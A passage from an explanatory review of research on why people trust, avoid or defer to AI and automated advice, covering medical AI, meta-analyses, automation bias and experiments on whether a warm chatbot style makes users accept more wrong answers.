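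It remains odd that people gave an algorithm more weight when predicting attraction but avoided one that offered dating advice. The experiments differed in several ways. The dating advice experiment measured clicks on an advertisement, which show interest in a service rather than acceptance of its advice. Logg and colleagues' participants compared the algorithm with 48 strangers from an earlier study, who had no obvious expertise in romance. Those participants were also predicting someone else's feelings, whereas people who clicked on the advertisement were presumably looking for help with their own.

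### Medicine and the fear of being treated as an average case

Research on medical AI suggests that it does matter whether the advice is for oneself. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published experiments on whether people would accept screening, diagnosis and treatment from a machine, for conditions from stress to heart disease. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) summarises the results. People were less likely to use care from an AI than the same care from a human, and they would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than the other way round.

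In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly among providers that differed in type (human or machine), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Type mattered most, with a score of −29.8 for being a machine, followed closely by accuracy at 26.5. Price mattered much less, at −2.2.

Longoni and colleagues proposed that this resistance comes from *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to a patient. They tested this in later experiments by removing the reason for the worry. Resistance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the individual, when people were deciding for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the final decision.

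Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, on skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second. When a human and an AI were equally good, people leaned towards the human. Average ratings favoured the AI when it was slightly better (4.64 to 5.25) and more strongly when it was much better (5.48 to 5.97). Differences in accuracy affected ratings two to three times as much as whether the second provider was a machine.

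Longoni and colleagues replied that being a machine counts against a medical provider, but that a better record or lower price can make up for it. They said they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. The two teams agree that people preferred a superior AI to an inferior human, but less strongly than they preferred a superior human to an inferior AI. They disagree about whether to call that resistance. For over-reliance, the more important finding is that people will follow a machine even in medicine once they believe it performs better. The researchers supplied the accuracy figures in these experiments, but chatbot users mostly have to judge accuracy for themselves, and a persona may influence that judgment.

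### What the meta-analyses found

Experiments vary so much in their tasks, their measures and what they compare the machine with that individual ones can support almost any general claim about people and machines. In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to find a pattern by pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to their *capability–personalization framework*, people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer humans.

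The results fit this account. When both conditions held, the average effect favoured AI (d = 0.27), and otherwise it favoured humans (d = −0.50). Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time. With a d of −0.50, the human's rating would be higher about 64% of the time.

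Qin and colleagues also sorted the studies into four groups, dividing them at the median on each condition. Their supplement gives these averages, where a positive number favours AI:

| | Little need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Unsurprisingly, people avoid AI when they think it is worse at the job. The top right cell is more informative, because people there still preferred humans even though AI seemed relatively capable, as uniqueness neglect would predict.

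The framework predicts averages better than it predicts individual studies. Even in the top left cell, about 80% of true effects in new studies should fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some will show aversion where the framework predicts appreciation. The framework also compares groups of studies that used different tasks, and these may differ in other ways too. The experiments on uniqueness neglect give it useful support because they changed the degree of personalisation while keeping the medical task the same.

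The supplement also complicates Castelo and colleagues' account. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each task involved, but neither rating predicted where appreciation would occur. People still preferred humans on average (d = −0.20) for tasks that involved much reasoning and little need for personal treatment. Such tasks are not quite the same as those Castelo and colleagues call objective, but the result suggests that objectivity matters mainly because it affects how capable the machine seems, which is roughly what they argued too. The *machine heuristic*, an assumption that machines are accurate and unbiased simply because they are machines, could have the same effect.

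MIT Sloan illustrates the framework with skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even if an AI is more accurate. However, in the skin-cancer experiment that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed, people who saw that the AI was more accurate preferred it. The example holds if patients do not know about the AI's better record or do not believe it.

A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a milder effect overall, a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21). This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' figures, because an overall average depends on which tasks researchers studied. The average would be different if they had run more experiments on arithmetic and fewer on surgery.

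Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion has weakened over time and come close to zero in the most recent years. Judgments of AI's performance and competence improved the most. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion in earlier work may reflect how researchers set up their experiments. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from 287 results representing more than 119,000 people, describing the remaining reluctance to accept AI as small and decreasing.

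The first two meta-analyses do conflict over robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses. They may disagree because they measured different things. According to a comparison by Li and colleagues, Qin and colleagues examined preferences between AI and humans, while Zehnle and colleagues combined consumers' thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Robots also do different jobs from other kinds of AI, and people's worries depend on the job. A robot that serves food in a restaurant raises different worries from a machine that drives a car, and Zehnle and colleagues found especially negative responses in transport and public safety. If the two meta-analyses covered different mixtures of robots and jobs, each could be right about its own studies. Settling the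 question would take a reanalysis that uses the same categories for both, or experiments that give the same job to a robot and a bodiless system. The conflict matters little for text chatbots, since they have no body.

The findings on attitudes and behaviour, by contrast, do not conflict. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in what people said about AI than in what they did. Zehnle and colleagues looked at change over time and found that judgments of competence had improved most. Together, these findings give a reason not to infer behaviour from favourable ratings. People may increasingly describe AI as capable without becoming equally ready to act on its advice.

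People may also rate a machine lower than a person but rely on it just as much. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. Participants saw the artificial partners as less competent and less likeable, but their trusting behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, did not differ significantly. A further statistical test strongly supported there being no difference in trusting behaviour, but was inconclusive for self-reported trust.

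This is a problem for simple versions of the displacement claim, which hold that people defer to machines because they seem more competent. How competent a partner seems evidently does not always predict how much people rely on it. But the studies covered many kinds of partner, including robots, virtual characters and imagined partners, and an overall average could hide opposite effects in different settings.

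### Advice in the age of language models

The articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis all date from 2022 or earlier, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that year. The algorithms in them include weather-style forecasting models, hiring software and robot waiters. People who now use a chatbot every day may think of something quite different when they read "an algorithm".

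More recent studies label the sort of written advice that a language model could give. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two preregistered studies in which 2,280 people read scenarios of patients getting medical advice. Everyone read the same information, but they were told that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated it as less reliable and less empathetic if they were told an AI was involved, whether or not a doctor was too.

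The lower rating for the doctor working with an AI seems to conflict with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people did not mind a medical AI if a human doctor made the decision. However, Longoni and colleagues asked about using a provider, and a patient might be willing to see a doctor who consults an AI but still think slightly less of the doctor's written advice.

People rated the same words as more or less empathetic depending on who they thought had written them. A persona designer who tests how warm a text sounds without telling readers that it comes from an AI could therefore overestimate how warm it will seem in use.

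The label may matter less outside medicine. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Castelo and colleagues' account might suggest aversion on the subjective questions, but people may regard even the subjective parts of economics as suitable for a machine.

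*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which participants still found health advice more credible from a human nurse than from an AI. But the kind of advice often mattered more than its source, and people trusted advice more when it seemed intuitive. If that holds for chatbots, the most dangerous wrong answers may be the ones that match what users already expect, however the source is labeled.

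### Source labels and response styles

Nearly all of these experiments, including the recent ones with written advice, compared source labels, not response styles. A label can raise or lower reliance on AI in general without making people rely on a warm assistant any more or less than on a neutral one. For example, if people resist medical advice because it comes from an AI, they should resist it from both.

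A gap would appear only if the wording changed a belief about the adviser that the label had not already settled. A warm assistant that refers to a patient's particular circumstances might ease her fear of being treated as an average case, and she might then accept more of its medical advice, whether or not it is right. A terse assistant might seem more like the accurate formula people imagine before they see it make a mistake.

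## Why do people defer to automated systems?

Research on automation offers four main explanations for why people accept a machine's output without checking it. They may assume that machines are objective, expect them to be nearly perfect, want to save effort, or feel that the machine has taken on some of the responsibility. An assistant's tone could plausibly change how objective and accurate users assume it is. Its effect on effort and responsibility is less obvious, since a curt answer saves as much work as a friendly one.

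### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in her NASA report. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could be wrong.

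The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, which gave students six chances to make an omission error. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it, who also had no prompt for these events, missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students made a commission error by following the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Only one student made no commission errors, and almost a quarter made all six.

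Even so, students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was right about the other 88. An aid can therefore make people more accurate overall while making them much worse at catching its mistakes. This is likely to happen with any AI assistant that is usually right.

The experiment compared an automated aid with no aid. No group had a human co-pilot calling out the same prompts, so the results show that people check less when they are prompted, but not whether it matters that the prompts come from a machine.

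*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this experiment and others like it. It connected automation bias with complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias also depends partly on attention, so someone can overlook a gauge without having any particular opinion about machines. They also argued that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

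They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though training may reduce it. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's recommendations and told others that they must. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Commission errors averaged 3.84 out of six in the first group, 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. Only the lessons significantly reduced commission errors, and they did not significantly reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

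### Assuming that machines are objective

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, treats the machine heuristic as a rule of thumb that people apply without much thought. They use it only when they encounter a cue, such as a robotic voice or the word "automated", and already believe that machines are objective and precise.

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the machine heuristic with a travel agent, either human or machine, that asked people for private information. Penn State reports that people who believed in the heuristic trusted the machine agent more, while the type of agent made no difference to those who did not. The average effect of a machine-like cue therefore depends on how many users hold the belief, and an experiment that reports only the average may combine a large effect on some people with none on others.

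Sundar suggested that believers trust a machine because they assume it will not gossip or try to exploit their data. This is a belief about intentions, which the stereotype content model classes under warmth rather than competence. A machine may therefore gain trust by seeming to have no motives, even if it does not seem friendly. Sundar also pointed out that the people who build and run the machine, who do have motives, can exploit this assumption.

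The heuristic includes both favorable and unfavorable beliefs about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure how strongly people hold it, and identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Research on content moderation also distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate than people, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make subtle judgments. An AI's flat, impersonal style could bring either belief to mind.

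The displacement claim depends heavily on the machine heuristic, but the travel agent experiment supports the claim only indirectly. The experiment compared a machine with a human, so it does not show whether an impersonal tone has any additional effect on users who already know they are dealing with a machine.

### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

In a 2007 review comparing trust in people with trust in machines, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argued that people expect other people to make mistakes but expect automation to be almost perfect. A machine's error is therefore more surprising and reduces trust more than a person's error does.

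In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. They initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people abandon an accurate formula after seeing it make mistakes.

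However, people do not need to think a machine is nearly perfect to follow it. Students in the flight simulator guessed that their aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its false recommendations, against gauges they knew to be right, so expecting errors was evidently not enough to make them check for them. They received no feedback during the main trials, so they were not shown their errors, and the joystick kept them busy.

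### Trust after errors, by human-like and machine-like agents

If people expect perfection only from machines, they should trust a machine-like adviser more than a human-like one at first, but lose that trust faster. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested how trust falls in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents fell less, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the researchers gave the agents human-like ways of repairing trust after an error, the differences between them largely disappeared.

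That supports the idea that machine-like advisers lose trust faster, but it does not show that they start with more. The two are easy to confuse because, if advice eventually becomes worthless, sensible users should end up with no trust in any agent, so the agent that began with the most trust will lose the most. Resilient trust is also not a benefit here, because someone who keeps trusting a human-like agent as its advice gets worse is relying on it too much.

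A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, casts doubt on this resilience. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations' accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The replication makes de Visser and colleagues' result too uncertain to base a persona on, though it used a different task and different agents, so it does not prove them wrong.

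If both halves of the theory are true, though, their practical importance would depend on how often users notice errors. Suppose users accept 70 of every 100 wrong answers from an impersonal assistant and 60 from a human-like one, and each error they notice lowers the first figure by 10 and the second by 3. After one noticed error, users still accept slightly more wrong answers from the impersonal assistant (60 versus 57), but after two they accept fewer (50 versus 54).

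Now suppose that both assistants are wrong on 2% of questions and users notice one error in ten. Users then notice one error in every 500 questions, so the impersonal assistant's faster loss of trust takes about 1,000 questions to outweigh its higher starting point. For someone who asks five questions a day, that is more than six months. These figures are invented, but in general, when users rarely notice errors, how much they trust an assistant at the start matters more than how quickly they would lose that trust. A machine-like persona would then keep whatever advantage it gets from being expected to be perfect, because users would miss most of the errors that should correct that expectation.

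Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to notice as models improve, because the output becomes more convincing. There would be fewer errors, but users would have less practice finding them.

### Saving effort

People have limited time and attention for checking answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users may simply accept a model's output when a task demands more thought than they can spare. They need only believe that the model is good enough, not that it is objective.

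Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are short problems with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

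In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Of these, 121 had no AI to consult, and the other 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

| | AI correct | AI wrong | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people consulted the AI | 54.4% | 52.8% | n/a |
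| AI's answer followed, when consulted | 92.7% | 79.8% | n/a |
| Final answers correct, consulted or not | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

People who consulted the AI followed about four in five of its wrong answers. A signal detection analysis of how often they accepted right and wrong answers shows some ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity d′ of about 0.6) but a strong tendency to accept both (criterion c of about −1.1).

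The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the wrong answer by themselves. Those with no AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, across all questions, including those on which people never opened the chat. Correct advice raised it by about 25 points.

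Access to the AI also raised people's average self-rated confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who got more questions with a faulty AI were not significantly less confident. They had no feedback, so few could have known that anything was wrong.

Shaw and Nave ran two later experiments, one with time pressure and the other with payment for correct answers and feedback after each question. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both. Feedback and payment together may have made people somewhat more careful but did not eliminate the effect. This suggests that noticing an AI's errors does not always reduce people's reliance on it as much as research on forecasting formulas would predict.

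It is harder to say whether these people surrendered, because the experiments recorded their answers but not how much they thought about them. Someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied its answer. Individual differences offer some evidence that effort was involved. People who enjoy hard thinking consulted the AI less and did better on questions where it was wrong, as did people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. But once they had consulted it, those who enjoy hard thinking were not reliably less likely to follow its errors. Trust in AI mattered more at that stage, and each additional standard deviation of trust more than tripled the odds of following a wrong answer.

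People may also defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own judgment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research that found this effect in both laypeople and doctors. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Chatbot users also usually see the AI's answer before forming their own.

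### Handing over responsibility

People may also check less because they feel less responsible for checking when a machine can do it. At the end of the flight simulator experiment, students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who believed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate also tended to make more of both (0.44 and 0.59).

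These correlations are fairly strong for a questionnaire, but they came from 39 people who answered after the task. Students who had followed the aid closely may have described themselves as off-loading responsibility because of how they had just behaved. The two beliefs may also overlap, since it makes more sense to give a job to an aid that seems good at it.

A similar effect among people is *social loafing*, or putting in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when spotting brief flashes on a screen. To test whether a second person would reduce or worsen automation bias, she had 48 students fly the simulator alone and 96 fly in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Having a partner might have helped the pairs catch more errors but also made each person feel less responsible.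 These two effects could have cancelled out, but the experiment could not separate them.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who over-rely on a system typically don't intend to off-load responsibility. They give the example of lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers remained responsible for the brief, and presumably never decided that they weren't. If responsibility plays a part in such cases, it is probably because people vaguely assume that someone or something has already done the checking.

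### Doctors and erroneous advice

Professionals with relevant training also accept a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

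According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, both in the group offered error-free recommendations and in the group offered flawed ones. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

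Those averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, and doctors who received a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one, so some of the gap may come from losing good help rather than from following bad advice. Shaw and Nave's experiment, which included people without an AI, found both effects.

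In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The ratings indicated which recommendations were suspect, so the doctors who saw them may have scored higher without becoming more careful in general.

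Similar results are common in medicine. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, although experts and more self-confident participants were less likely to follow it.

It is less clear that doctors follow this advice because it comes from a machine. *Do as AI say* (2021) gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. They often failed to reject inaccurate advice under either label, and showed neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation. Doctors with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with the advice. Receiving a diagnosis may have anchored them to it and led them to look for signs that it was right, as a colleague's mistaken note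 might also have done.

### Automation bias with a warm chatbot

The definition of automation bias doesn't refer to tone, and a friendly chatbot's output can replace a user's own checking just as the simulator's prompts did. Ibrahim and colleagues accordingly treat automation bias and human-like language as two influences that can act on the same user at once. Automation bias is sometimes treated as a problem with cold, instrument-like systems, probably because research on it began in cockpits.

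*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two studies in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous images and then heard whether a robot agreed. The robots had introduced themselves as fallible and their advice was random, but people often reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed. People deferred to both more and less human-like robots, and human-like social behaviour increased their trust only modestly.

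If a designer had removed the social behaviour from those agents, most of the deference would presumably have remained. It would have been there all along, for reasons unrelated to how sociable the agent was, so it would be a mistake to call it displacement.

The same applies to chatbots. Suppose users accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from a warm assistant, 32 because checking is tiresome or seems to be somebody else's job, and 8 because the assistant is friendly. Without the warmth, they should accept only 32. If they still accept about 40, something else must have made up the difference. The most likely candidates are the machine heuristic and the expectation of near-perfection, which could plausibly become stronger when an assistant sounds more like a machine. The displacement claim therefore needs evidence that an impersonal tone adds to deference, not just that people defer to impersonal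 machines, since they also defer to friendly ones.

Research on human-like design gives this only limited support. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while competence produced more trust in machine-like ones. One would expect this result if people judge a machine-like assistant mainly by how capable it seems. But most of the experiments in the review that varied human-like features found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions.

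People's trust may also change without changing which advice they accept. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared an adviser shown as a realistic humanoid robot with one shown as a disembodied camera eye. Its underlying model predicts that the humanoid may seem more trustworthy but that people will use its advice no more accurately, because appearance doesn't indicate when an adviser is likely to be wrong.

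## Does a warm style lead people to accept more wrong answers?

A warm style probably makes people somewhat more willing to accept a chatbot's answers, including wrong ones, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 199 people. In that experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that users of a warm chatbot agreed with more of its errors than users of a neutral one, and the increase for correct answers was almost as large. Other experiments have found smaller effects or none, though most of them measured trust, persuasion or general reliance rather than how many errors people accepted.

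### The same answers with and without warmth

The experiment used six four-option questions covering finance, geography, law and biology. Yazan and colleagues chose questions that real chatbots get wrong because sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. One was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which transmits disease but doesn't eat people.

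The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, displayed its answer as soon as each question appeared, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. To keep the content the same in both styles, the researchers produced the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional language, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

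The results are in log-odds, which are easier to understand as odds ratios. The odds of accepting an answer are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. Warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72, which roughly doubled the odds (*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05). The other figures in this table come from the same conversion, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

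| | Odds ratio, warm compared with neutral | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | .030 |
| Agreeing when the chatbot was right | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | .057 |
| Agreeing, all questions | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | .347 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | .225 |

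Doubling the odds of accepting a wrong answer less than doubles the chance. Someone who would accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from the warm chatbot would accept about 25 from the neutral one. The confidence interval for that second figure runs from about 15, which would be a large improvement, to 38, which would be hardly any.

Although warmth made people agree with more errors, it did not significantly reduce their accuracy, even on questions that the chatbot got wrong. This may be partly because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the mosquito could still choose one of two other wrong animals, so some of the people whom warmth persuaded would have been wrong anyway. Across all the questions, estimated accuracy was slightly higher among users of the warm chatbot, who also accepted more right answers.

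If friendliness makes people less careful, they should also check a warm chatbot less. The experiment did not show this, but the effect could easily have gone undetected. People mostly followed their own habits, with 82 of the 199 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The odds ratio for the effect of warmth on visiting such a site was 0.55, with an interval from 0.10 to 3.1, so warmth could have greatly reduced or greatly increased checking. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, so less checking of that kind might not have reduced accuracy much.

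Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm. They rated it 4.78 on average on a seven-point warmth scale, above the midpoint of 4, and rated the warm version 5.66. Yazan and colleagues had given the neutral chatbot no instructions about tone because GPT-4.1 already sounded fairly neutral to them when it answered factual questions. The study therefore compared a moderately friendly assistant with a warmer one, and its results do not show how people would respond to one that sounded cold or mechanical.

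### More willing to agree, or worse at judging?

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because it was statistically significant and the effect on right answers was not. But the two p-values, .030 and .057, fall just either side of the conventional .05 threshold, and the odds ratios are almost the same. Effects of equal size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant one. To show that warmth matters more when a chatbot is wrong, the researchers would have needed to test the difference between the two effects. With estimates this close, that test would have found no significant difference.

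The odds ratios for right and wrong answers are similar, which suggests that people became more willing to agree in general. Suppose that users of the neutral chatbot accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With the odds ratios from the experiment, users of the warm chatbot would accept about 89% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. In terms of signal detection, their criterion for accepting an answer is more lenient, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is about the same.

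Yazan and colleagues instead suggest that participants who found conflicting information online were unsure which source to believe, and that warmth made them more likely to believe the chatbot. If so, warmth should matter most when the chatbot is wrong, because other sources are most likely to contradict it then. The results are compatible with this explanation but don't particularly support it. Warmth could equally have made people a little more agreeable before they looked anything up.

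An earlier experiment measured general willingness more directly, because its participants had no answers to judge. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with help from an AI agent. They saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look up the answer later. Relying on a correct answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and choosing to look it up scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay.

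Each of the three experiments had 50 participants. In the greetings experiment, each participant played with two agents that expressed confidence in the same ways, but one began half of its replies with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" Greetings raised perceived warmth by 33.2% on average and reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised both the most, warmth by 49% and reliance by 2.9%. "I'm here to help" raised warmth by about 26% but had almost no effect on reliance.

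The average increase in reliance was statistically significant, so the greetings seem to have had some effect, but a large change in perceived warmth produced only a small change in behaviour. How confident the agent sounded mattered far more. In another experiment, players relied on an agent about 95% of the time when it used its most confident phrases, and on a different agent about 10% of the time when it used its least confident ones. A designer who removed the greetings but made the assistant sound more certain could therefore increase reliance overall.

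The game showed that friendliness can make people slightly more willing to rely on an answer before they know what it is, which fits with warmth raising agreement with right and wrong answers alike. The results do not show how many wrong answers people would accept after seeing them. Someone who saw "Riga" given as the capital of Estonia might remember that the capital is Tallinn and reject the answer, however friendly the greeting was.

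### Whether warmth works by suggesting competence

Greetings also raised the agent's perceived competence, by 8.1%. This agrees with the halo effect Fiske and colleagues describe in judgments of individuals, and it may explain why greetings increased reliance. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how differently they saw the two agents and compared the groups' reliance. The correlation with reliance was 0.96 for perceived competence and 0.78 for perceived warmth. When the researchers considered these together with how human the agent seemed, competence was the most important.

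These correlations look stronger than they are. Averaging people into groups removes most of the differences between individuals, so correlations between groups can be very high even when the link across individuals is weak. Players also rated the agents after the game, so those who had decided to rely on an agent may have then concluded that it was competent. To find out whether perceived competence causes reliance, researchers would have to change how competent an agent seems while keeping everything else the same.

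Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, came closer to doing this. They instructed a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, varying the two independently. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, talked to all nine combinations about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. On a seven-point scale, trust was about 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the least warm. Part of the competence effect was probably justified, because a chatbot told to be less competent is likely to give worse answers.

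Nearly all the increase in trust came between minimal and medium warmth. Going from medium to maximal warmth added only about 0.06 points, which was not significant. If people's acceptance of answers follows the same pattern, making an effusive assistant moderately friendly would have little effect on how often people accept its answers. Designers would have to remove most of its warmth to see a difference.

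Yazan and colleagues found an effect when comparing a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one, which does not fit this pattern well. Warmth may change what people accept without changing how much they say they trust the source. The odds ratio of 2.05 may also be an overestimate. But the two experiments used different scales and models, so one study's "medium" may not match the other's "neutral".

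A much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found no effect on perceived competence. In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each chatted for a few minutes with a version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability. The more human design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and less regular reply times. The more sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

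People rated the version that combined human-like design with sociability 0.39 points more human, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent. If warmth increases reliance mainly by making an assistant seem more capable, this friendliness should have little effect on whether people believe what the assistant says. The greetings in the trivia game may have suggested competence because players had little else to judge the agent by, whereas a few minutes of conversation gives people better evidence of what a chatbot can do.

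### Why trust and liking are not enough

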